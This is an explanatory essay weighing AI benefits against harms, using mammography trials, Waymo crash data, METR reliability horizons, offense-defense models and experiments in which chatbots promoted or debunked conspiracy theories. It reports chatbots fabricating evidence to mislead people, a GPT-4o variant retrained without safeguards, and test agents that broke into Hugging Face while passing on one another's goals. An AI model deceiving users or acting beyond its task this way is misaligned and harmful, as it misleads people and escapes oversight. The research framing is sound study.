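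Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up later, so many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, while others may have grown too slowly to ever hurt anyone. The improvement held for invasive cancers, which is reassuring, but none of these results measures deaths from breast cancer.

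Two other prospective studies in the systematic review also found gains, but smaller ones. Combining all three, the review estimated a 13% rise in cancers found, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. It advised against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions. The most certain benefit is that radiologists save time, which matters in a country that is short of them.

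The program was good at one task and had little access, since at least one radiologist read every examination. A hospital that let it dismiss examinations alone would save more time but lose the radiologist who might catch its mistakes. Michigan's agency removed its checkers without first finding out what would happen, whereas the Swedish researchers removed about half of the checking in one randomly chosen group and counted the missed cancers.

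### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower (interval 87 to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers.

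A company has an interest in such a result, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. Driverless-car companies have to report even minor bumps, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

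That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities, who would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance. The count could easily have been anywhere from 49 to 82 by chance, which would mean a reduction of about 59% to 75%. The rate was 76% lower than for people in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the data covered few miles, it was 4% higher.

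There are several reasons to be careful with these figures:

- Many of the taxis were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering all US operators of driverless cars, found nobody inside in about half of driverless crashes. A smaller share of driverless crashes injured someone, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that difference. This affects the injury figures more than the count of crashes.
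- The human drivers' cars were often older. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) argues that a fair comparison would use newer cars with automatic safety features.
- Crash rates leave out other harm. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions taxis that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles and added to traffic. A Waymo also hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in 2026.

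Even after a generous allowance for all this, Waymo is probably safer than the average driver where it operates. The company's own later figures are stronger. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* reports that across 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. That implies about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones.

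The result does not apply to driverless cars in general. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a free driving program called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It had only six of the 14 skills they looked for, and it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

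The Swedish and Waymo results also bear on the claim about delay. Waymo says it now prevents one serious crash about every eight days, so by its own figures a year without its fleet would mean about 46 more. That is real harm, but it would come from delaying one narrow system. Waymo opened its public service in 2020 and the Swedish trial began in 2021, both before ChatGPT was released. A later slowdown in general-purpose models would not have stopped either one.

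### If a system is useless, is it harmless?

The dual-use reply is that if a technology can do serious harm, it can also bring large benefits. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A", so the reply implies that a technology that cannot bring large benefits cannot do serious harm. Anyone who accepts the reply and thinks that AI is mostly useless should conclude that it is mostly safe.

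A single useless but harmful system would refute both versions. The free driving program would be one if somebody put the version Liu and colleagues tested on public roads, because a taxi that crashes every 330 miles is useless. A defender of the reply could answer that driverless cars as a technology are useful, as Waymo shows. But this makes the reply true by making it vague, since almost any technology has some useful version, and its existence doesn't help people injured by a bad one.

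Newton's essay started an argument about this point. He divided critics of AI into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who think it "is real and dangerous", and put himself in the second group. As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year, and a list of uses. For example, an Australian bank said AI had halved its customers' losses from scams, and another system detected tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice.

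As evidence of danger, he quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and the quotation includes no estimate of how much of the rise was due to AI.

Newton thought that people in the "fake" camp were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while developers raised the ceiling. He associated this camp with Gary Marcus, who had given examples of things that OpenAI's early models could not do. By the time of GPT-4, the models could do most of them. Newton accused the camp of taking comfort in the idea that AI would soon go away.

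Marcus, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, called the two camps a false dichotomy. He said Newton wrongly assumed that a stupid or overrated AI can't be dangerous. He thought that AI is real, and that large language models are wildly overrated but already dangerous despite their limits. He also complained that Newton's list mixed language models with single-purpose programs, so the successes of one kind made the other look good.

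Marcus was partly unfair to Newton, who wrote that both camps agree AI could go very badly. Newton never said that a weak system must be safe. But in his essay he treats progress in ability as the main reason to worry, and he says little about systems that cause harm because they don't work.

In one of Marcus's examples, an army might choose targets with a language model known to make things up. The harm there would come from the model's weakness. His other examples, propaganda and deepfakes, depend on the model being good at something. A program that ignores facts may be useless to a historian, but its fluent prose is as useful to an honest advertiser as to a propagandist. These examples show that a system can be dangerous even if it is stupid in some ways, but not that a useless system can be dangerous.

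David Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, gives a better example of a useless system that did harm. ShotSpotter sells police departments microphones meant to detect and locate gunfire. According to Karpf, its real problem was that its error rate never got low enough for police to rely on it, though early critics assumed that it worked and worried about surveillance. Police departments spent millions of dollars on it, and officers harassed Black residents and tried to jail some of them because of it. Karpf cites a 2024 newspaper report on a New York audit that found the system wasted officers' time.

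The best defense of the contrapositive is that people stop using things that don't work, so a useless system will soon lose its access. This often happens with products that customers pay for and judge themselves, but it is less likely when the buyer cannot easily measure the errors or when someone else suffers from them. The first newspaper report that Karpf quotes on ShotSpotter came twelve years before the report of the audit. Michigan's agency could demand money from the people its software accused, so it had a reason to keep the software running.

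Few critics seem to hold the view that Newton described. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, an essay by a self-described skeptic and friend of Marcus, sorts skeptics into eight groups and lists whether each thinks that AI is fake or sucks. The answer is "no" for seven groups and "kind of" for the eighth, commentators hostile to Silicon Valley. These answers are the writer's impressions and don't come from a poll.

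Newton turned out to be right about the ceiling. Recent models have found mathematical proofs and software flaws that anyone who still thinks AI is fake has to explain. Marcus had expected language models to stop improving soon, but he said he wouldn't "bet the entire species on it" and wanted governments to prepare at once. His point about useless systems holds even if the best systems improve, because police departments and benefits offices don't always buy the best ones.

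### Are the warnings marketing?

A related charge is that warnings about AI are a way of selling it. If danger is a sign of power, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. Andreessen says this of people who build AI and warn about it. He quotes John von Neumann's remark that "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin," which was about Robert Oppenheimer's regret over his part in creating nuclear weapons.

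He also accuses safety researchers of taking salaries and grants to spread alarm, and businesses of using sincere reformers as cover, as bootleggers benefited from the religious campaign to prohibit alcohol. In his view, large AI companies support regulation because it will keep out smaller competitors.

A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Andreessen accepts this and then discusses the arguments themselves. He has a motive too, since his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments restricted them.

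The charge is strongest when a developer is the only source for a claim about its own system's abilities, as with Anthropic's figures on the espionage campaign. It is much weaker when the harm is embarrassing. A company might profit from a rumor that its model is clever enough to threaten the world, but not from reports that its chatbot helped a woman stop taking her epilepsy medicine. The evidence about harm from error comes mostly from judges, auditors, journalists and the people affected. Some of these people have a financial interest because they are suing, but they have no interest in advertising AI.

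Karpf's separate complaint about marketing strengthens the warning about modest systems. He says that "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured", referring mainly to promises such as the claim by OpenAI's chief executive that his company's AI will solve all of physics. Karpf argues that such predictions exist to attract investors, and that they also persuade institutions to rely on systems that are not ready. In terms of the formula for harm from error, hype increases the number of uses and makes people less likely to check the results, without improving reliability.

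Karpf gives the example of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. The Swedish trial began five years later, and a radiologist still had to read every examination.

### Testing the reply on each route to harm

The reply infers ability from danger. Whether it can do so depends on what makes a system dangerous.

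The reply is hardest to defend when the harm comes from error. Suppose an office uses a program to make 100,000 decisions a year. Each correct decision saves $50, each uncaught error costs someone $1,000, and staff catch half the errors. The benefit is 100,000 × *r* × $50, where *r* is the program's reliability, and the harm is 100,000 × (1 − *r*) × $1,000 × 0.5.

| Reliability | Yearly benefit | Yearly harm |
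|---|---|---|
| 99% | $4.95 million | $0.5 million |
| 90% | $4.5 million | $5 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $25 million |

If access stays the same, a worse program does less good and more harm, so greater harm is evidence that a program is less useful, contrary to the reply. The false accusations in Michigan were no reason to expect the same software to be good at protecting people from false accusations. A better program might have protected people, but it would have done so because of its own abilities, not because the old one was dangerous.

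When a chatbot misleads people in distress, the bad advice is an error, but people believe it partly because the chatbot writes well and seems to understand them. Those abilities could also help someone who is lonely or confused about a diagnosis. The reply therefore has some force here, although these abilities do not protect people from bad advice.

The reply is most convincing when the danger is misuse. A person who wants to do damage needs a system that is good at some task, and honest people can usually use the same ability. Claude helped a group of spies, and it also sped up Anthropic's investigation of them. Language models that help beginners grow cells in a laboratory could help students who mean no harm, and those students far outnumber attackers.

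An ability can be useful without helping people defend against its misuse. The claim about benefits is true of Grok's image editor, which had many innocent uses, but a woman whose photograph strangers had altered could not protect herself by altering photographs. X reduced the number of such images by limiting who could use the feature. The claim about defense is more plausible for autonomous weapons, because a drone that can find and follow a target might be able to intercept another drone. Even for misuse alone, the claim about defense therefore needs separate evidence for each ability, and people have gathered the most evidence in computer security.

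When harm comes from many systems together, the abilities of each one are a poor guide to whether AI can also help. In the example of the two battery shops, each pricing program did its job well and benefited its owner. A customer could use her own AI system to look for a better price, but it would find both shops charging $3. Her system might be much more capable than theirs and still be no use to her. A rule about how shops may set prices would help, and so would a third shop.

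The reasoning about misuse partly applies to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even though nobody intended the attack. Breaking in took skill that defenders can also use to find flaws before attackers do. The agents also passed on one another's goals without questioning them, but that habit was not a skill defenders could use. People at OpenAI ended the incident by stopping the test runs after they found out about it.

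Gradual disempowerment is a stranger case because it requires AI to be very useful. Everyone might enjoy cheaper goods for a while. The reply's claim about large benefits would be true, but those benefits would be why companies and governments no longer needed people.

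## Why harm and help can be unequal

When a criminal and an honest worker use the same system, one may benefit much more than the other, partly because they need different levels of reliability. Many attacks have to succeed only once, while much useful work has to go right nearly every time.

### Retries and long jobs

If an attacker makes *n* attempts, each with a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

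1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attacker who tries 60 times with a system that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, though the same system would be useless in most offices. An honest worker might have a far better system, which gets each step of a job right 95% of the time, but it would complete a 20-step job without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The attacker's figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. Suppose a burglar's tool opens 5% of all locks and always fails on the rest. He has a 5% chance of getting into one particular house, however many times he tries. To reach a 95% chance of getting in somewhere, he has to try 60 different houses, which is fine if he is willing to rob any of them. A spy who wants one company's files can't switch targets in this way.

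Failure may also expose the attacker. If each failed attempt carries some chance that the police catch him and end the campaign, his overall chance of success falls quickly:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success within 60 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |

A cost per failure has a similar effect. If a successful attack is worth $10,000 and each attempt costs $10, an attacker with a 5% success rate earns an average of $490 per attempt. If each failure also costs him $1,000, perhaps because he has to replace a blocked account, he loses an average of $460 per attempt. Defenders can therefore discourage attacks without making attempts less likely to succeed.

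Honest users can retry too. If someone checks each of the 20 steps and has the system redo any that it got wrong, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job about 95% of the time. Drug researchers can throw away thousands of bad molecules to find one good one. Some attacks are also long jobs, as the novices in the virus trial found. The advantage goes to whoever can easily recognize a failure and try again before it does damage, which is often but not always an attacker.

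### What METR's time horizons show

METR's tests show how quickly a system's usefulness falls as the required reliability rises. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the same measure for success four times in five. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that these figures measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it.

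Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as only about four hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus complained that people were alarmed by a chart that required only 50% success, even though reliability is the main problem with these systems.

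The two horizons give a rough estimate of how long tasks can be at higher success rates. If the model's results follow METR's usual curve, its odds of success equal 16 hours divided by the length of the task. Its odds on a four-hour task are therefore 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. On the same curve, the model would be 95% reliable on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

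Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to think the 10-minute figure could be too high. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so shortening a task from 30 minutes to 10 may add little reliability. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so the gap between four hours and 16 is probably real.

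METR's results also show that repeated attempts at a task are often not independent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But because GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks, retrying could not have raised the share it solved much above two-thirds.

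Real work is harder than these tests. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that very few of METR's tasks punish mistakes, so even the 80% horizon may overstate what a model can do where one wrong action causes lasting damage. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

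Naam calculates from company data of this kind that AI reaches 80% success on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR's figure of four hours is higher partly because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert might need as little as a tenth of the time.

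People also can't quickly tell when some kinds of useful work have failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, published in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Each further attempt would have given the staff another design to read.

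The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be mostly a delay. METR finds that the two have grown at similar rates. If both double every four months and the 50% horizon is four times as long, then in eight months new models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks where current models succeed 50% of the time. But Naam finds that success on OpenAI's own tasks has grown much more slowly than the charts predict. An attacker could also do a lot of damage in eight months.

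### When both sides get better tools

Even if attackers and defenders improve equally, the offense-defense balance can change. This balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent an attack or repair the damage. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to the balance as both sides invest more. The paper treats a better tool for finding software flaws as an increase in investment, since it lets each side find more flaws for the same effort.

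In their simplest model, a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defenders have missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*),

as long as neither side has found them all. For a program with 100 flaws, equal effort gives these results:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
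|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both invest more in finding flaws, the added investment favors attack at first and defense later. Early on, each side finds only a few flaws, and mostly different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this effect "gap exploitation". Later, the defenders have found so many of the flaws that few remain for the attacker, which they call "defensive saturation".

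Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasion. An attacker with a small army can concentrate it where the border is thinly defended, but because the border's length is limited, a large enough defending army can hold all of it. France's Maginot Line, for instance, did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

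Defenders benefit in this way only if they can fully cover every point of attack and reliably stop attacks there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that ships can do this against missiles. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and 80% of interceptors hit, two missiles out of 10 get through, or 20 out of 100. If the ship fired enough interceptors to form a solid wall, they would probably collide with one another. Defending drones can hover, coordinate and each stop several attackers, so full coverage is more plausible for them, though far from certain. Russell's worry about mass drone attacks therefore remains unresolved.

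The software model may overstate the attacker's advantage because it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools and find the same flaws, the attacker has fewer left to use. But the model may also understate that advantage, because it ignores flaws that programmers add later and treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, although repairs take time. The model doesn't establish how close real defenders are to saturation, but it does show that giving everyone the same tool can make people less safe for a while.

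In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) think attacking is often easier than defending because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. They also stress that the same AI system can favor attackers in one area and defenders in another.

### Bostrom's urn and the historical record

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers inventions against which there may be no defense. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

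His main example is an imagined world in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. A government in the imagined world could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method, and it could not confiscate every piece of glass. Because nearly everyone would be able to attack, many cities could be destroyed even if only a tiny number of people wanted to do it.

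Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most unpopular crimes.
- Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together.
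- People have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

A black ball would be a counterexample to the dual-use reply's claim about protection. In Bostrom's imagined world, nuclear physics might still provide cheap electricity, but that electricity would not protect anyone from the bombs.

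History gives some reason to doubt that technology upsets the balance so badly. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable effect on biological attacks. The share of people who die in war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies moved from fighting with swords to using airstrikes.

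A possible explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. Hackers need secure computers, and invaders have to hold the land they take, so a technology that makes attack easier also weakens the attacker. By this argument, anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

The balance between offense and defense can change a lot while the death rate from war stays steady, because deaths also depend on how often countries choose to fight. The figures on war are therefore weaker evidence than they look. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a common view that machine guns and barbed wire shifted the balance strongly toward defense before the First World War. That did not prevent the war or make it less deadly. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* describes a model in which two states are worst off when attackers have a middling advantage. A large advantage makes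 war likely but shorter and cheaper, while a middling one requires expensive armies and still leads to some large wars.

We also can't learn much about individuals from national averages. With rapid-fire guns and explosives, one attacker can kill far more people than before. But Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasingly more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers.

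A good record also cannot rule out rare disasters. If each of 100 powerful inventions had carried a 1% chance of being a black ball, there would still have been about a 37% chance that none was. The historical evidence is a good reason to doubt that every cheap new tool will transform crime and war, but it is much weaker evidence about a single unusual invention.

### Do attack and defense need the same skills?

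The dual-use reply would be more convincing if attackers and defenders needed the same abilities. Van Merwijk proposes roughly this in *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short and openly tentative essay. Van Merwijk argues that people would need an AI system with broadly all the same capabilities to defend indefinitely against misaligned AI systems that could threaten humanity's existence.

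The reasoning is that attackers and defenders both have to understand the target and search it for weaknesses. A hacker who changes sides can become a good security specialist because both jobs require the same knowledge. In some parts of a conflict, the two sides even do the same thing, as when soldiers and guerrillas shoot at each other.

If the thesis is right, a system that is good at attacking has many of the skills a defender needs, which supports the reply. But it also means nobody can rely on a weak AI system to defend against a strong one. People would have to build a system as capable as the one they fear and keep control of it.

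Equal skill does not guarantee equal results, either, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. A defender with a 99% chance of finding each of 100 independent flaws still has a 63% chance of missing at least one.

Van Merwijk also suggests why the thesis might be wrong. An attacker has to find a weakness, but a defender can sometimes rule out many weaknesses without finding any of them. With formal verification, for example, programmers prove mathematically that software cannot fail in certain ways, which takes very different skills from hacking. Physical barriers can also work without matching the attacker's skill. A company can refuse a dangerous DNA order without knowing how to grow a virus. Such barriers are particularly promising against systems of modest ability, which are less likely to find a way around them.

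### Harm that cannot be undone

Harm and benefit can also differ in how long they last. Two systems might each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, but engineers can restore the first in a month, while a failure of the second destroys something irreplaceable. Over 50 years, the first disrupts normal life for half a month on average. The second has a 39% chance of causing a permanent loss, and disrupts normal life for about 11 years on average.

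Releasing a technology can be irreversible too. Bostrom points out that people cannot un-invent things. OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o from its consumer app because the model ran on computers the company controlled. But a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot recall the copies, even if someone later discovers a dangerous use for it.

Benefits can also last. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, and people have benefited every year since. A repaired software flaw usually stays repaired, so defenders can build on earlier work, as they do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. The imbalance is greatest when the harm is death, because no later benefit can make up for it.

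### Who bears the harm

A system's total benefits can exceed its total harm even though the people it harms gain nothing. Suppose a company's program saves a million customers $20 each and wrongly costs 1,000 other people $15,000 each. The program saves $20 million and causes $15 million in losses, for a net gain of $5 million. The 1,000 people still bear their losses unless someone compensates them, and in Michigan compensation took almost nine years.

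If the program harmed 2,000 people, the losses would rise to $30 million and exceed the gains. The customers would still save their $20, and the company would have no financial reason to fix the program or stop using it unless the victims could make it pay for their losses.

Protection is often unequal too. Corsi and colleagues note that people with poor internet connections, little technical knowledge or a language barrier may be unable to use AI to defend themselves. They can still be attacked by people who use it. For example, a bank might buy a system that recognizes faked voices, while a pensioner who gets a call from someone faking her grandson's voice has only her own judgment. If criminals then give up on the bank and call more pensioners, better defenses for one group could increase harm to another.

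People can benefit from an AI system they never use. If Waymo's taxis are safer than human drivers, they protect pedestrians who have never ridden in one. When a company uses AI to find and repair a flaw in a popular program, everyone who installs the repair is safer, including people who could never have found the flaw themselves.

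## Two experiments that ran the same tool in both directions

Harm and help are hard to compare when the evidence for each comes from a different system, such as an app that digitally undresses people in photographs and a program that reads breast X-rays. Two research teams avoided this problem by using the same AI ability for both. One had chatbots argue both for and against conspiracy theories. The other used protein-design software to get past a safeguard against biological weapons, then helped repair it.

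### Chatbots for and against a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who rated it between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them a chatbot instructed to argue either that the theory was true or that it was false. People typically sent four or five messages over about five to ten minutes, then rated the theory again.

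The instructions for the two kinds of chatbot differed only in whether they said to argue for or against a theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a chatbot that argued against a theory was nearly always defending the correct position.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI, a research organization, had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot debunked it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one point in favor of debunking to four points in favor of promotion, so a large average advantage for either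 side is unlikely.

The average effects were similar, but they were spread differently across people. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion tended to convince many people that a theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking convinced a smaller number to give theirs up. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because people who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points and people who start below 40 can't fall that far. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably lacked room for a large rise.

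People also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments higher, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. One possible reason is that they had all chosen a theory they half believed, which the debunking chatbot had to contradict. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, the overall ratings favored the debunking chatbot, so this preference may not be general. But these results are a reason to doubt that users will abandon a misleading chatbot as they would a product that plainly doesn't work.

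The second experiment, with 814 participants, used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. The safeguards made no detectable difference. When told to promote the theory, the model tried to do so in 97% of conversations, the same share as the retrained version. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against it, and the difference was again not significant.

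### An instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the chatbot to invent evidence and told it always to use accurate and truthful arguments. The harmful effect shrank to 4.55 points, while the helpful effect was 10.98 points, not statistically different from before.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the chatbot did not. It often started laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it argued for the theory but less effectively. The average rise there must have been about 7.8 points, since 0.85 × 7.8 − 0.15 × 14.4 is about 4.5. Weaker arguments therefore account for about four points of the roughly seven-point drop from the second experiment, and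 the chatbot's failure to take its assigned side accounts for about three. Costello and colleagues attribute more of the drop to that failure.

With the standard model, it would take about 1.1 misleading conversations to cancel out one helpful one (12.9 ÷ 11.9), compared with about 2.4 with the truthfulness instruction (10.98 ÷ 4.55).

The remaining 4.55 points show that a chatbot can mislead people without saying much that is false. The fact-checking program rated only 5.9% of the chatbot's claims for the theories as false, down from 22.8% in the second experiment. But a chatbot can select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. This practice, called paltering, is hard for fact-checkers to deal with because each claim can pass a fact-check on its own.

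The drop in the harmful effect could partly reflect who took part, because the researchers recruited the second and third groups separately and the third group was about 11 years younger on average. They also did not register the third experiment in advance. The gap between promotion and debunking within that experiment is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random.

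The instruction is also a limited defense against misuse, because whoever sets up a chatbot writes its instructions, and a propagandist would leave this one out. It is more useful to a company that wants to keep its own product from misleading people.

### A model that mostly refused

A refusal that developers train into a model is harder for a propagandist to avoid. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, compared four of the most capable models then available. Each had its developer's usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. Three usually tried to promote the theory, as instructed. GPT-5.2 tried to promote it in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead.

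These are the results from all four experiments for chatbots with instructions to promote a theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Its claims rated false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 27% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 23% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 85% | 6% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
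| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

Making more false claims did not reliably make a model more persuasive. Claude's share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude changed people's views at least as much.

The three models that complied also had larger effects than GPT-4o in the helpful direction, lowering belief by 17 to 25 points. The comparison is rough because the participants were different people and the newer models wrote about twice as much. But it fits the dual-use reply's premise that a stronger ability serves both harmful and helpful ends.

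OpenAI made both GPT-4o, which almost always complied, and GPT-5.2, which seldom did, so a company's models can become much less compliant without becoming less capable. Costello and colleagues conclude that developers have to design this behavior in, though the experiment did not examine how OpenAI produced it. One careful developer also can't protect everyone, because a propagandist whose request GPT-5.2 refused could have used any of the other three models.

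### Corrections and posts

Afterward, the researchers showed everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory a notice that it might have used false information, then had them talk with a new chatbot that rebutted the false claims one by one. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence and fell to 10% after the correction.

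That was an extreme case, but the averages moved the same way. In the first experiment the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where people had started. In the second it left them 3.2 points below. In the fourth experiment people who had talked with a debunking chatbot also got a correction, which did not undo the debunking. This is better evidence that truth has an advantage than anything in the first conversations, because the same procedure removed false beliefs and left accurate ones in place.

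The conditions were very favorable, though, and a real propagandist offers none of them. The correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the full transcript. Participants had to complete the correction, and they had just acknowledged that they had probably seen false claims.

The fourth experiment also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, support fell by 20.8 points.

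When the models followed instructions, debunking shifted posting about three times as much as promotion did. The paper's much larger ratio, 28 to one, includes conversations in which a model refused to mislead, so it reflects GPT-5.2's caution as well as people's. Debunking had the larger effect even among people whose private belief had not moved the way the chatbot argued. They may have worried that sharing something false would hurt their reputations.

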